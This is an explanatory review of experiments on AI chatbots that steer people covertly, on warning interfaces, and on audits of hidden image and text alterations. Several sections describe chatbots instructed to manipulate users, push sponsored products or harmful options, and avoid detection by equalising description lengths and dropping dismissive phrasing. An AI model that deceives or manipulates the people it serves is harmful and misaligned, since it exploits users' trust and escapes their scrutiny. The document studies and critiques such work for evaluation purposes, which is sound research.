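Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. They got its price in cash instead, but the researchers learned that this would be necessary only after collecting the data. Participants did not know that software had randomly marked a fifth of the books they saw as sponsored. Because the marking was random, the sponsored books were no better or worse on average, so without promotion people should have picked one about 20% of the time.

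Five groups of about 400 people took part. One used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models and also showed the sponsored book first. The neutral chatbot used the books' standard descriptions. The persuading chatbot had instructions to push people towards sponsored books. The labelled chatbot had similar instructions, but participants got a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books. The covert chatbot had instructions to push sponsored books without letting anyone detect it.

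Afterwards, participants answered yes or no when asked "Did you notice any bias" in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books the system had seemed to favour.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Correct picks, among those who reported bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
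| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chatbot | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Covert chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Neither showing a book first nor replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot made much difference, but the instruction to persuade made a very large one. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models.

The persuading chatbot wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others. It nearly always praised the sponsored book in superlatives and often tied it to the reader's tastes, while it added caveats to the alternatives or described them in a flat phrase. Disparaging the alternatives predicted sponsored choices better than praise did. But the researchers did not randomise these tactics, so the chatbot may have added more caveats in conversations with people who were easier to persuade.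 Each reader saw only one description of each book and could not know that the sponsored book would have got a lukewarm sentence if it had not been randomly chosen for sponsorship.

The stakes were low. Participants could swap their book for $1, and in every group more than 60% did, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People in the persuading group kept their books about as often as people in the other groups. Salvi's team takes this as a sign that the chatbot created genuine conviction. It at least suggests that persuaded people valued their choices no less than the others did. But most participants apparently didn't care much which book they got, and it may be harder for a chatbot to steer people who are spending their own money.

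### What the detection score counts

The headline figures for noticing are the detection scores, 17.9% for the persuading chatbot and 9.5% for the covert one. A participant's score is the share of the books they picked out that really were sponsored, and anyone who reported no bias scores zero. The group's score is therefore roughly the share who reported bias multiplied by how accurate those people were. For the persuading chatbot:

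0.223 × 0.801 ≈ 0.179

Scoring "no bias" as zero makes the result look more dramatic than it is. If the researchers had required everyone to name a book, as in a forced-choice test, a group that had noticed nothing would have scored about 20% by luck, which is higher than 17.9%. If the participants who reported no bias had guessed at random, the scores would have been about 33% for the persuading chatbot and 27% for the covert one. They might have been higher still, since someone with a faint suspicion can answer "no" and still guess better than chance.

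The simpler figures are easier to interpret. With the persuading chatbot 22.3% of people reported bias, and with the covert one 14.6%. About 11% reported bias even with the neutral chatbot, which makes a reasonable false-alarm rate, although it isn't a perfect one because the neutral chatbot did show sponsored books first. For the persuading chatbot:

d′ = z(0.223) − z(0.107) ≈ −0.76 + 1.24 = 0.48

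The same calculation works for the choices, with the share who chose a sponsored book in place of the share who reported bias:

d′ = z(0.612) − z(0.268) ≈ 0.28 + 0.62 = 0.90

The persuading chatbot's effect was therefore clearer in people's choices than in their reports. Each figure uses one answer per person, so this comparison avoids the averaging problem found in priming experiments. For the covert chatbot, the figures are 0.19 for reports and 0.38 for choices. With groups of this size, the gap for the persuading chatbot is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap for the covert one could be.

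Another calculation also suggests that the persuading chatbot influenced people who did not report bias. It raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points compared with the neutral one. Even if everyone who reported bias had switched to a sponsored book because of it, they would account for only 22.3 of those points. At least 12 points, give or take sampling error, must have come from people who reported nothing. The same calculation is inconclusive for the covert chatbot, which raised sponsored choices by 13.8 points, while 14.6% of people reported bias. It would be strange if the covert chatbot had influenced only the people who noticed, but that cannot be ruled out from these numbers alone.

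A bigger problem is that "no" may not mean that the person missed the promotion. Only 39.9% of people with the labelled chatbot reported bias, although they had read a warning and could see the word "Sponsored" next to the promoted books. Some of the other 60% may have overlooked the labels, but many probably saw them and did not think of a sponsored recommendation as bias. Likewise, someone who noticed the persuading chatbot's strong praise for one thriller may have thought the book was simply a good match. Participants had also just chosen a book, and may not have wanted to say that a biased chatbot had persuaded them to choose it.

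### What concealment costs

The instruction to avoid detection reduced both noticing and influence. Reports of bias fell by about 8 percentage points, and sponsored choices fell by about 20. The comparison is not strictly randomised because the two groups took part in separate studies three weeks apart, but that gap seems unlikely to explain a 20-point drop.

It is fairly clear from the transcripts that the trade-off arose because the features that made the persuasion noticeable were largely the ones that made it work. Salvi's team had told the covert chatbot to keep its descriptions similar in length, because a long pitch beside four short ones looks suspicious. The difference in length shrank from 67 words to 29. The chatbot also made about half as many special appeals to the reader's tastes and mostly stopped dismissing the alternatives in a flat phrase. Together, the measured differences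 in tactics and wording statistically account for over 90% of the fall in influence.

The covert chatbot may not be the most concerning of the five, although Salvi and colleagues call it that because it kept much of its influence while being nearly invisible. On the d′ scale, concealment cut both influence and noticing by about 60%, so the covert chatbot was less influential but no harder to notice relative to its influence. If people who reported bias were influenced as much as everyone else, the persuading chatbot influenced about 27 people in every 100 without their reporting any bias, and the covert one influenced about 12. A company that wanted to sell sponsored books would therefore do better with the persuading chatbot, unless getting caught were expensive.

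Evaluators should not assume that the best-hidden version of a system causes the most unnoticed influence. A version that a fifth of people notice can still influence more people without their noticing than a better-hidden version does.

### Suspicions that people volunteer

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advice that would harm people who followed it. The 233 participants worked through three hypothetical dilemmas, either about spending money or about emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying something excessive or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI agent.

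The agent came in three versions. The neutral version tried to help the user. The manipulative version had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option. The third version had the same kind of goal and a list of manipulation strategies from psychology, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

In the financial dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6% with the agent that had the strategies, and 28.3% with the neutral agent. In the emotional dilemmas, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, respectively. The article's abstract gives different figures for the financial dilemmas, 62.3% with the manipulative agent and 35.8% with the neutral one, without explaining the discrepancy.

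These gaps partly reflect the neutral agent's good advice. It moved people to the best option in 31.7% of financial cases, compared with about 5% for the other two agents. No group chose without an agent, so the experiment compares bad advice with good advice and can't show how much the manipulation changed the choices people would have made alone.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation, mainly because most of them called the manipulative agents helpful. But a person can find an adviser helpful and still suspect an ulterior motive. The researchers counted only the participants who mentioned such a motive unprompted in their feedback, and never asked whether the agent seemed to have one. Counting unprompted mentions is the least sensitive kind of awareness check.

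In the financial dilemmas, 13.2% of people with the manipulative agent mentioned a motive anyway, as did 28.9% with the agent that had the strategies and nobody with the neutral agent. The psychological strategies may therefore have made the manipulation easier to spot without making it work better, unlike in the bookshop, where the conspicuous tactics were also the effective ones. However, the percentages correspond to 5 and 11 people out of 38, and a difference that small could easily be chance. In the emotional dilemmas, fewer than 10% of people in each group mentioned a motive, and the groups did not differ significantly.

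### Does pointing out manipulation help people resist it?

The evidence on warnings and labels is mixed so far. Warnings did not detectably help people who wrote with a biased autocomplete assistant. In the bookshop, the warning and labels lowered sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that labels don't work, because the confidence interval runs from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise.

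A more detailed warning worked much better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot had secret instructions to push them towards a harmful belief, for example by steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half of the participants used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on it tagged each manipulative reply. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and described the hidden incentive it might serve.

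Participants rated the belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and those with it moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78% (d = 0.50). The DISARM group also noticed the manipulation more, rating the advice as more biased (5.55 out of 7 compared with 4.30) and trusting the chatbot's intentions less.

That result calls for caution for three reasons. First, the tags were unrealistically good because they came from the chatbot's own plan, where it had to name its tactic before writing each reply. When Smith and colleagues had an AI classifier identify the tactics from the conversation alone, it agreed with human readers barely more than chance would predict, and the readers agreed only moderately with each other. Second, the interface helped people notice the influence but also told them the chatbot's goal. Participants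 who have read that the chatbot is trying to get them to take financial risks can guess which answer looks sensible when they rate a belief about financial risk. Third, people without DISARM rated the advice 4.30 out of 7 for bias, just above the middle of the scale. No group talked to an honest chatbot, so it is unclear whether that rating reflects suspicion or is how people would rate any chatbot. The 15-point shift is good evidence that the chatbot influenced people, but not that they failed to notice.

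In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) found that people resisted manipulation, but found no sign that they noticed it more. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a partly scripted chatbot. At ten fixed points, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or introducing a topic the user had not raised, and participants then had to accept or reject its suggestion. At one point, it called one hotel a gem and described a cheaper, better-rated one in a single dull sentence.

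One group had no protection, and two groups learned about the tactics beforehand. For the other two, when a classifier detected a tactic, an animated dog barked, named the suspected tactic, and asked a question to make the person think again. One of these groups could dismiss the question, and the other had to write an answer before continuing. Everyone could flag any message that seemed manipulative.

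Participants with the dismissible warning followed 53.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 71.7% for unprotected participants. This was the only significant reduction. Of the 30 people with this warning, 4 chose the worse hotel, compared with 15 of the 30 who had no protection. Yet they flagged 4.3% of the manipulative messages, about the same as the unprotected group's 3.7%, and afterwards rated manipulative tactics as slightly less present (3.12 compared with 3.51 out of 7). Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be distinct.

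That may be true, but the flags are weak evidence for it. A barking dog had just told these people which tactic the chatbot seemed to be using, so they had little reason to report it again with a flag. Flagging was optional for everyone, and 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message. A low rate of flagging therefore reflects how people use the button more than what they noticed. Replaying some messages afterwards and asking participants which were manipulative would have been a much better measure.

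It is also too early to say which kind of warning is best. The other three protected groups followed between 59% and 63% of the suggestions, and the group that had to write an answer did not differ significantly from the group that could dismiss the question. With 30 people in each group, a simple comparison can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.7 or more. As with the speed dates, any effect that reached significance was likely to appear large.

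Neither experiment shows that people became better at telling manipulation from ordinary advice. Warnings might just make people reject more of a chatbot's suggestions, including good ones. This could matter in practice because the classifier behind the dog disagreed with the script on about a fifth of the chatbot's messages, mostly by raising an alarm when none was planned. An evaluator could test for this effect by adding a group whose chatbot is honest but occasionally triggers false alarms. If warnings help people tell the difference, that group should still accept most of the chatbot's advice.

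People also need a reason to resist. The worse hotel had lower ratings and a higher price, and the beliefs in the DISARM experiment were harmful. Sponsored books, however, were as good as the others on average, so a reader who saw the label and liked the description lost nothing by choosing one. This may largely explain why the "Sponsored" label had so little effect. Even after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people in the persuading group who kept their book instead of taking the dollar fell only from 37.6% to 32.4%.

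### The large research programmes

The largest set of experiments comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Gausen's talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, which covers work with nearly 100,000 participants, defines human influence as getting people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. This is close to the definition of unnoticed influence, but it also includes influence that people notice.

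Gausen describes five ways to test for influence. The simplest is a refusal benchmark, which checks whether a model refuses requests to manipulate people. A more realistic test has the model talk to a simulated user over several turns. Experts can also try to provoke bad behaviour, and companies can search the logs of real conversations. The last and most expensive is a randomised experiment with people. Gausen considers this the gold standard because the same argument may persuade one person and annoy another, so a test of the model alone can find persuasive arguments but not show whom they would persuade. Simulated people can also respond differently from real ones, as when the simulated headline readers responded to softer wording that real readers ignored.

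The institute's three main experiments all measured outcomes:

- In a study of deception, 16,000 people played games in which they had an incentive to keep a secret if their conversation partner was an AI. According to Gausen, AI systems were better than humans at getting the secret out of them.
- A study of persuasion with 77,000 people found that larger models were more persuasive, with frontier models producing shifts of 12 to 16 percentage points. Extra training could make small models about as persuasive as the frontier ones.
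- In a study of relationships, 3,500 people talked to AI systems over a month. The researchers adjusted how strongly each system encouraged people to treat it as a companion. People came to want more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less.

Gausen doesn't describe an awareness check in any of these. The deception games come closest to having one. A player who realises that the partner is an AI has a reason to keep the secret, so revealing it suggests that the player did not realise. This is weak evidence, because a player who suspects an AI may still let something slip or decide that the risk is worth taking. The relationship study raises the question of whether people knew that their wanting no longer matched their enjoyment. An evaluator could have asked them each week to predict how much they would enjoy the next conversation, then compared the predictions with their ratings afterwards.

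Google DeepMind's main study in this area is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reportedly had 10,101 participants. Researchers measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to one of three conditions, measured their attitudes again, and gave them a chance to act on their views (Google DeepMind, 2026). One condition involved no AI. In the other two, a model steered people, with explicit steering in one and without it in the other, a contrast that resembles Sabour's two manipulative agents. The condition without AI improves on Sabour's design because it gives a baseline that does not depend on the quality of a neutral chatbot's advice.

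The study separates efficacy, meaning how well a model changes people's minds and behaviour, from propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative tactics. A model could have high propensity and low efficacy if it constantly used clumsy flattery, or the reverse if it rarely manipulated anyone but did it well. Salvi's instructions told the chatbots that participants had agreed to be deceived, so the bookshop experiment measures what models can do when someone asks them to, not how often they would push products unasked.

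Neither efficacy nor propensity measures whether people noticed the influence. The outline of the study includes a survey after the task, which might contain a question about noticing, but no separate awareness check. If 10,101 people were divided equally among three conditions, a comparison of two of them could reliably detect a d of about 0.07, smaller than the effect of retouching in the hiring example, but it would still not show whether the people who shifted had noticed the steering.

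| Research | Outcome | Tactics | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Choice of book | Coded from transcripts | One yes-or-no question, then naming books |
| Sabour and colleagues | Switches to harmful options | Counted for the agent with strategies | Unprompted comments |
| Smith and colleagues | Change in belief | Taken from the chatbot's plan | Ratings of bias and intentions |
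| Poonsiriwong and colleagues | Suggestions followed | Scripted, then checked by people | Flags and one rating |
| Google DeepMind | Attitudes and behaviour | Propensity | No separate check in the outline |
| Gausen (AI Security Institute) | Secrets, beliefs and attachment | Automated tests of models | None described |

All the awareness measures in the last column rely on what people chose to report. None is a full forced-choice test, and only the two experiments with a neutral chatbot, Salvi's and Sabour's, provide something like a false-alarm rate.

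### What safety frameworks cover

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "Critical Capability Level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model that reaches such a level could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. This one covers models with powerful manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically. Google DeepMind still called it exploratory in March 2026.

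This threshold depends on how much a model can change what people think and do. That makes sense for a framework about severe harm, since a model that openly talked thousands of people into a disastrous decision would be dangerous whether or not they noticed its methods. But a company can therefore apply the framework properly without running an awareness check.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, puts more emphasis on whether people notice the influence. The code is voluntary and helps companies comply with the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It is separate from the Act's ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a). Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess harmful manipulation as one of four specified risks from their most advanced models. The code describes this risk in terms of persuasion, deception and personalised targeting,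 especially over several turns of conversation and where people are unaware of the influence or could not reasonably detect it. It does not specify how to measure that awareness.

Neither document's description of manipulation specifically mentions altered faces, altered voices or edited text, though both are broad enough that a severe case might count, such as a campaign that subtly altered a candidate's face for millions of voters. A beauty filter that makes applicants look slightly more competent falls far short of that level of harm. Many filters also run on small specialised models, which the Code of Practice does not cover.

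The usual tests would also miss such a filter. A refusal benchmark measures whether a model refuses requests to manipulate people, and a request to smooth someone's skin is not such a request. A search of the conversation logs for flattery, guilt or false urgency would find nothing, because the recruiter who sees the photograph never talks to the software.

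## How can alterations be found without asking the people exposed?

An auditor can find a hidden filter by running a photograph through the software and comparing the result with the original. This input–output audit needs no participants and no access to the software's code. For the retouching app, the auditor might upload a few hundred portraits, download the results, and measure how much smoother the skin became. The hard parts are choosing a measure that captures the changes that matter and distinguishing consistent bias from random variation.

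### Measuring changes to an image

The simplest measure is pixel difference, the average change in the numbers that make up the image. It is exact, but a poor guide to what people would notice or respond to. Suppose one app brightens a whole portrait by 3 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, so the average difference is 3. Another app reshapes the eyes, which changes 1% of the pixels by 60 levels each:

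average difference = 0.01 × 60 = 0.6

By this measure the brightening is five times as large a change as the new eyes, though the eyes would probably matter more to a recruiter. Moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel, which nobody would care about, can give a bigger difference than either.

Perceptual-similarity scores are designed to reflect how different two images look to people, so a one-pixel shift counts for little. A widely used one, LPIPS, runs both versions of an image through a neural network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal responses. Its developers weighted those responses to match people's judgements of which distorted images look closest to an original. But the score measures only how large the difference is, so a filter that makes an applicant more attractive could get the same score as one that makes them less attractive.

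An auditor has to score a particular quality, such as attractiveness or skin tone, to find the direction of a change. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave three AI image editors 84 portraits, balanced by race, gender and age, and 20 instructions, such as to present the person as a senior executive. None of the instructions mentioned race or skin colour. Two AI models rated, on a five-point scale, whether the skin in each of the 5,040 results had become lighter or darker. Depending on the editor, 62–71% of the results were rated as having lighter skin. The rate was 72–75% for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44% for portraits of White people.

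People's ratings showed much less lightening than the AI models' ratings did. On the same 500 images, the AI models' average ratings for the three editors ranged from 3.46 to 3.64, while people's ranged from 3.18 to 3.22. Since 3 is neutral, the AI models' ratings showed roughly three times as much lightening. The human ratings confirmed that lightening varied by race, so the comparison between groups is better supported than the headline rate. The audit also lacked a neutral edit for comparison, such as a plain request to sharpen the portrait. This baseline would have been useful because putting someone in an executive's office can change the light on their face.

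### Attractiveness scores and 27 image generators

The audit by Alvero and colleagues is a good test of automated scores because people rated some of the same faces. The researchers asked 27 image generators for pictures of people in various occupations, without mentioning looks, and compared 51,300 generated faces with 89,435 photographs. Because generators create faces from scratch, there were no originals, so the comparison can show that a generator's faces tend to be attractive but not that it altered anyone's face.

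Three programs scored every face for attractiveness, rating the generated faces on average 1.23, 0.94 and 0.43 standard deviations higher than the photographs. Then 550 people rated a sample of 1,374 faces and also found the generated ones more attractive, for all 23 generators with enough rated faces to compare.

The programs agreed only moderately with people about individual faces, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.61. At 0.48, a program's score accounts for about 23% of the variation in human ratings (0.48²), and at 0.61, about 37%. The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was the program with the lowest correlation. It had reached 0.92 on photographs from the collection used to train it, but that collection's ratings came from people in China, while the audit's raters were American and many of its faces were synthetic. The 0.92 was therefore little help in predicting how well the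 program would do in the audit.

The programs also suggested that newer generators were getting closer to ordinary photographs. People did not see the same trend:

| Generator | Gap in automated scores (standard deviations) | Gap in human ratings (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
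| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |

People rated only about 33 faces per generator, so each figure from their ratings is uncertain by perhaps 0.3 points either way. OpenAI's slight fall could therefore be real or due to chance. Midjourney's rise is harder to reconcile with the trend in the automated scores. Three other recent generators had no gap or a negative one on the automated scores, yet people clearly rated their faces above the photographs.

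Alvero's team suggests that programs trained on real photographs may fail to detect what makes newer synthetic faces appealing, but did not test this. A correlation across individual faces also doesn't guarantee that the scores are accurate for comparing groups of faces. A program could rank the faces from each generator quite well and still score all the newest generator's faces too low because of their lighting.

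An auditor can sometimes work around bias in a score. The generators' White faces scored higher than their Black faces, but the scoring programs might simply have favoured White faces, so Alvero and colleagues also scored photographs of real people. On the main measure, the gap between White and Black faces was 0.23 in the photographs and 0.61 in the generated images, so a constant preference for White faces in the scoring program can't explain the whole gap in the generated images. The program might still raise a White face's score more than a Black face's for the same improvement.

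The researchers also considered using AI models in place of the participants in their hiring experiment. In a small pilot, they paired applicants with deliberately irrelevant images. The models could identify the images when asked but did not consistently take them into account when judging applicants, so the researchers dropped the idea. An automated score needs a similar check against people, on the same kind of images and comparison, before it replaces human participants.

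### Measuring changes to a text

For text, the simplest measure compares how often each word appears in the two versions. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI edits changed the meaning of student essays more than the students' own revisions did. They also calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and 1 when they share no words. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while edits by the AI model that changed the meaning least averaged 0.48.

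Word counts can miss a reversal of meaning, though. "The benefits do not outweigh the drawbacks" and "The drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" contain exactly the same words, so their divergence is 0. Software that compares meanings may also rate the two sentences as similar, because they are about the same topic.

Sentiment scores measure how positive or negative a text's wording is, and the way an auditor averages them can change the conclusion. *CLEAR* (2025) measured how an AI model changed the sentiment of arguments it was asked to improve. The mean change was +629%, but the median was −15%. The mean is so large because the calculation divides each change by the original text's score, so a nearly neutral text that goes from 0.001 to 0.05 counts as a rise of 4,900%. *CLEAR* interprets the result as rare but strong positive changes. The average scores before and after rewriting are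 more informative. They fell from 13.2% to 11.4%, so the rewriting made the texts slightly less positive overall.

Measuring stance, or which side a text takes, usually requires a judge that can follow an argument. Abdulhai's team used an AI model to classify essays as for, against or neutral. The judge must also be tested, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) describes a suitable test. An AI model rewrites a scientific sentence so that it claims more than the evidence supports, while keeping the facts, style and length the same. For example, "The drug may reduce pain" might become "The drug does reduce pain". An auditor can plant changes like this in a set of texts, then count how many the judge catches and how many harmless rewrites it wrongly flags.

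Omissions are harder to find because there is nothing in the new text to look at. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) gets around this by changing the source. It replaces one fact with a plausible alternative, leaves the summary alone, and uses a language model to calculate how probable the summary is given each version:

effect of the fact = log P(summary | original source) − log P(summary | changed source)

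One review complained about a headlamp's stiff headband. If the summary mentions the stiffness, changing "stiff" to "soft" in the review makes the summary much less probable. If the summary leaves out the headband, the change should have little effect on its probability.

### Separating a tilt from random variation

AI systems often give different answers to the same question. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs that were supposed to be identical. So if an auditor submits one CV under two names and gets two different summaries, the names may not have caused the difference.

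The remedy is to run the same input several times and use the variation between runs as a noise floor. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) does this for AI summaries of CVs. It measures the overlap between two summaries as the number of words they share divided by the number of different words in both together. It then compares the average overlap between summaries with different names to the average overlap between reruns with the same name:

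Δ = overlap across names − overlap within a name

If reruns with the same name overlap by 60% and summaries with different names overlap by 57%, Δ is −0.03, and the names account for that 3-point gap. The measured differences were small, but they went in this direction for every model tested and were larger towards the end of the summaries.

For yes-or-no decisions, the usual measure is the flip rate, the share of decisions that change when the name changes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* warns that a flip rate below the noise floor can't be attributed to the swap. This is true of the rate, but the direction of the flips can reveal a bias that the rate misses. Suppose reruns with the same name change about 10 of every 100 decisions, half in each direction. If swapping the name also changes 10, but 9 of them go against the applicant, the flip rate looks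 like noise even though applicants with the second name get 8 fewer interviews per 100.

The auditor's choice of what to swap also matters. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of AI triage in emergency departments, changed the patient's gender while keeping the name, and separately changed the name while keeping the gender and race. The audit of pain management used two names for each group, so that the effect of one unusual name would not be mistaken for a group effect. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same logic to any named person or organisation. If the evidence in a text stays the same, changing the name should not change how the model classifies the text.

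The AI edits all moved the essays in much the same direction, which Abdulhai and colleagues interpret partly as a drift towards supporting self-driving cars. Every essay was about self-driving cars, so the shared direction could also be a shift towards a more formal style. To help distinguish these explanations, an auditor could have the same models edit essays for and against several policies. Edits that favour one side would strengthen that side's essays and weaken the other's, while edits that only make the prose more formal would affect both sets alike.

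Outsiders can run such audits on products that people already use. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the non-profit AI Forensics tested the model behind Apple's automatic summaries of messages and notifications through the interface Apple offers to app developers. In one test reported in AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the model summarized 200 generated news stories. The summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time for White characters, 64% for Black characters, and over 80% for Hispanic or Asian characters. If there were only 50 stories per group, the difference between 53% and 64% could easily be chance, but the difference between 53% and 80% is less likely to be. Someone who reads only the summary can't see this bias, because they don't know whether it would have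 left out the ethnicity of a character from another group.

### How people found YouTube's altered videos

In 2025 YouTube altered some users' short videos, called Shorts, without telling them. Viewers had been complaining since June that faces and hair in some Shorts looked too clean to be real, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube gets caught using “machine learning” to tweak creators’ Shorts* (2025). TechRadar's *YouTube admits it’s been enhancing videos behind the scenes with machine learning* reports that the musician Rick Beato also noticed that a clip from one of his interviews looked filtered.

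Another musician, Rhett Shull, then did something close to an input–output audit. Shull had uploaded the same video to Instagram and YouTube, and compared the two copies. Windows Central's *It just looks wrong* quotes Shull as saying the changes were "a little difficult to tell" at first. They became clearer in details such as guitar strings, hair and the wrinkles in a shirt. The Instagram copy was an imperfect stand-in for the original, since platforms routinely compress and resize videos. Comparing both copies with the file on Shull's computer would have been stricter.

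YouTube confirmed the changes on 20 August, five days after Shull posted a video about them. Its creator liaison, Rene Ritchie, described an experiment on selected Shorts that used "traditional machine learning technology" to remove blur and noise, and denied that it involved generative AI or upscaling. Critics found this evasive because machine learning is a branch of AI. The distinction hardly matters to an evaluator, since the viewer gets an altered video either way.

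After more complaints, Ritchie announced on 26 August that YouTube was working on an opt-out. When the company introduced AI upscaling that October, it promised in *5 new features to help creators shine on TV screens* to keep the original files, label the upscaled versions and let creators opt out. YouTube can still change brightness, colour and clarity automatically. Under its *Video & audio quality enhancements* rules, creators can switch off these changes for future uploads but not for videos already on the site. Viewers can return to the original resolution of an upscaled video, but the rules include no similar control for the other visual changes.

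This case shows why complaints are an unreliable way to find alterations. Confirmation came about two months after the first suspicions, which arose largely because the processing made visible mistakes, such as changing the shape of ears. Even so, the changes were often hard to spot without a side-by-side comparison, according to the BBC report summarised in PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025). Software that smoothed skin just as much without distorting ears might have drawn no complaints.

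### What company records can add

YouTube's experiment covered only some Shorts, so an outside audit could easily miss it. If a platform alters 1% of videos at random, an auditor who uploads 100 test videos has a 37% chance of finding none of them altered (0.99¹⁰⁰). The company's logs could show which videos it altered, when, with which version of the software and for which viewers. Logs are also the only practical way to study an alteration that the company has since withdrawn.

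System instructions, which a company writes to direct its AI model, can reveal a bias that would take many test runs to find. In the autocomplete experiments, for example, one line told the assistant which side to argue. But instructions show what a company asked for, which may differ from what the model does. Apple told its new Siri to avoid bias, according to Notebookcheck's *Apple’s new Siri was explicitly commanded to prevent AI identity and bias*, but an auditor would still have to test whether it does. A bias can also come from training and may not appear in the instructions.

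Provenance records are stored with the file they describe. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Software that supports it adds a digitally signed record, which can list the tools used, the edits made and the source files. A cryptographic fingerprint links the record to the content, so if someone changes the pixels without updating the record, the two no longer match.

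These records work only if the editing software writes them and nobody removes them. Many websites and apps strip such data from uploads, so a photograph without a record may or may not have been retouched. The record may also be too vague. An entry for a colour adjustment doesn't show whether the applicant's skin became lighter unless the original is also available.

Without the original, an outsider usually can't work out what changed. Suppose a filter smooths skin by averaging neighbouring pixels. Values of 100 and 140 both become 120, and so do values of 118 and 122. Someone with only the result can't tell whether the skin was blotchy or already even. Forensic software may find traces of editing, and AI can generate a plausible "before" picture, but that picture is a guess. Auditors can supply their own originals, as AI Forensics did, and learn how the system treats those, but they still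 won't know what it did to a particular applicant's photograph last year.

### Alterations that may not influence anyone

Even a perfect audit shows only that software changed something, not that the change influenced anyone. The retouching in Alvero's hiring experiment raised automated attractiveness scores without detectably changing how people rated the applicants. Softening the wording of headlines did not detectably change how much readers trusted them. The size of an alteration is not a reliable guide to its influence, since reshaping the eyes changed far fewer pixels than the brightening did.

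Shull feared that the processed Shorts would make viewers suspect AI fakery and trust creators less. This is plausible, but comparing two copies of a video can't show whether it happens. Testing it would require randomly assigning viewers to watch the original or processed Shorts, then comparing how much they trust the person on screen.

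## How should a study measure a very small effect?

A study can measure a very small effect if it collects enough judgements, spreads them over many people and photographs, and sets in advance the smallest effect that would matter. If each person judges one applicant, detecting the d of 0.1 from the recruiter example takes about 1,570 people in each group, though a better design can require far fewer.

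Suppose an AI tool enhances job applicants' photographs. An evaluator wants to know whether it makes recruiters rate the applicants more highly, and whether it still does so at settings where recruiters can't detect the enhancement.

### The outcome and the smallest effect that matters

Applicants care most about getting an interview, but a yes-or-no decision hides how close it was, so a study needs more people to detect a small effect. For the employer who interviews only the top tenth, a d of 0.1 raised an applicant's chance from 10% to 11.9%. Detecting that difference from interview decisions takes about 4,400 people per group, nearly three times as many as ratings require. The evaluator should therefore make a hireability rating the main outcome and record interview decisions as well. Naming one main outcome beforehand also removes the temptation to report whichever of hireability, competence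 and trustworthiness changed.

The evaluator next chooses the smallest effect size of interest, meaning the smallest effect worth acting on. One way is to work backwards from the consequences. For the same employer, a d of 0.2 raises the chance of an interview to 14.0%, and a d of 0.05 raises it to 10.9%, or about 90 extra interviews for every 10,000 people who use the tool. An evaluator who decides that anything less than this is not worth regulating would set the limit at 0.05, though someone else could reasonably choose 0.1. Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest*, tested a procedure for choosing this limit with 57 memory researchers. Most of them settled on one, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the limits they chose were sensible.

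### The sample-size rule

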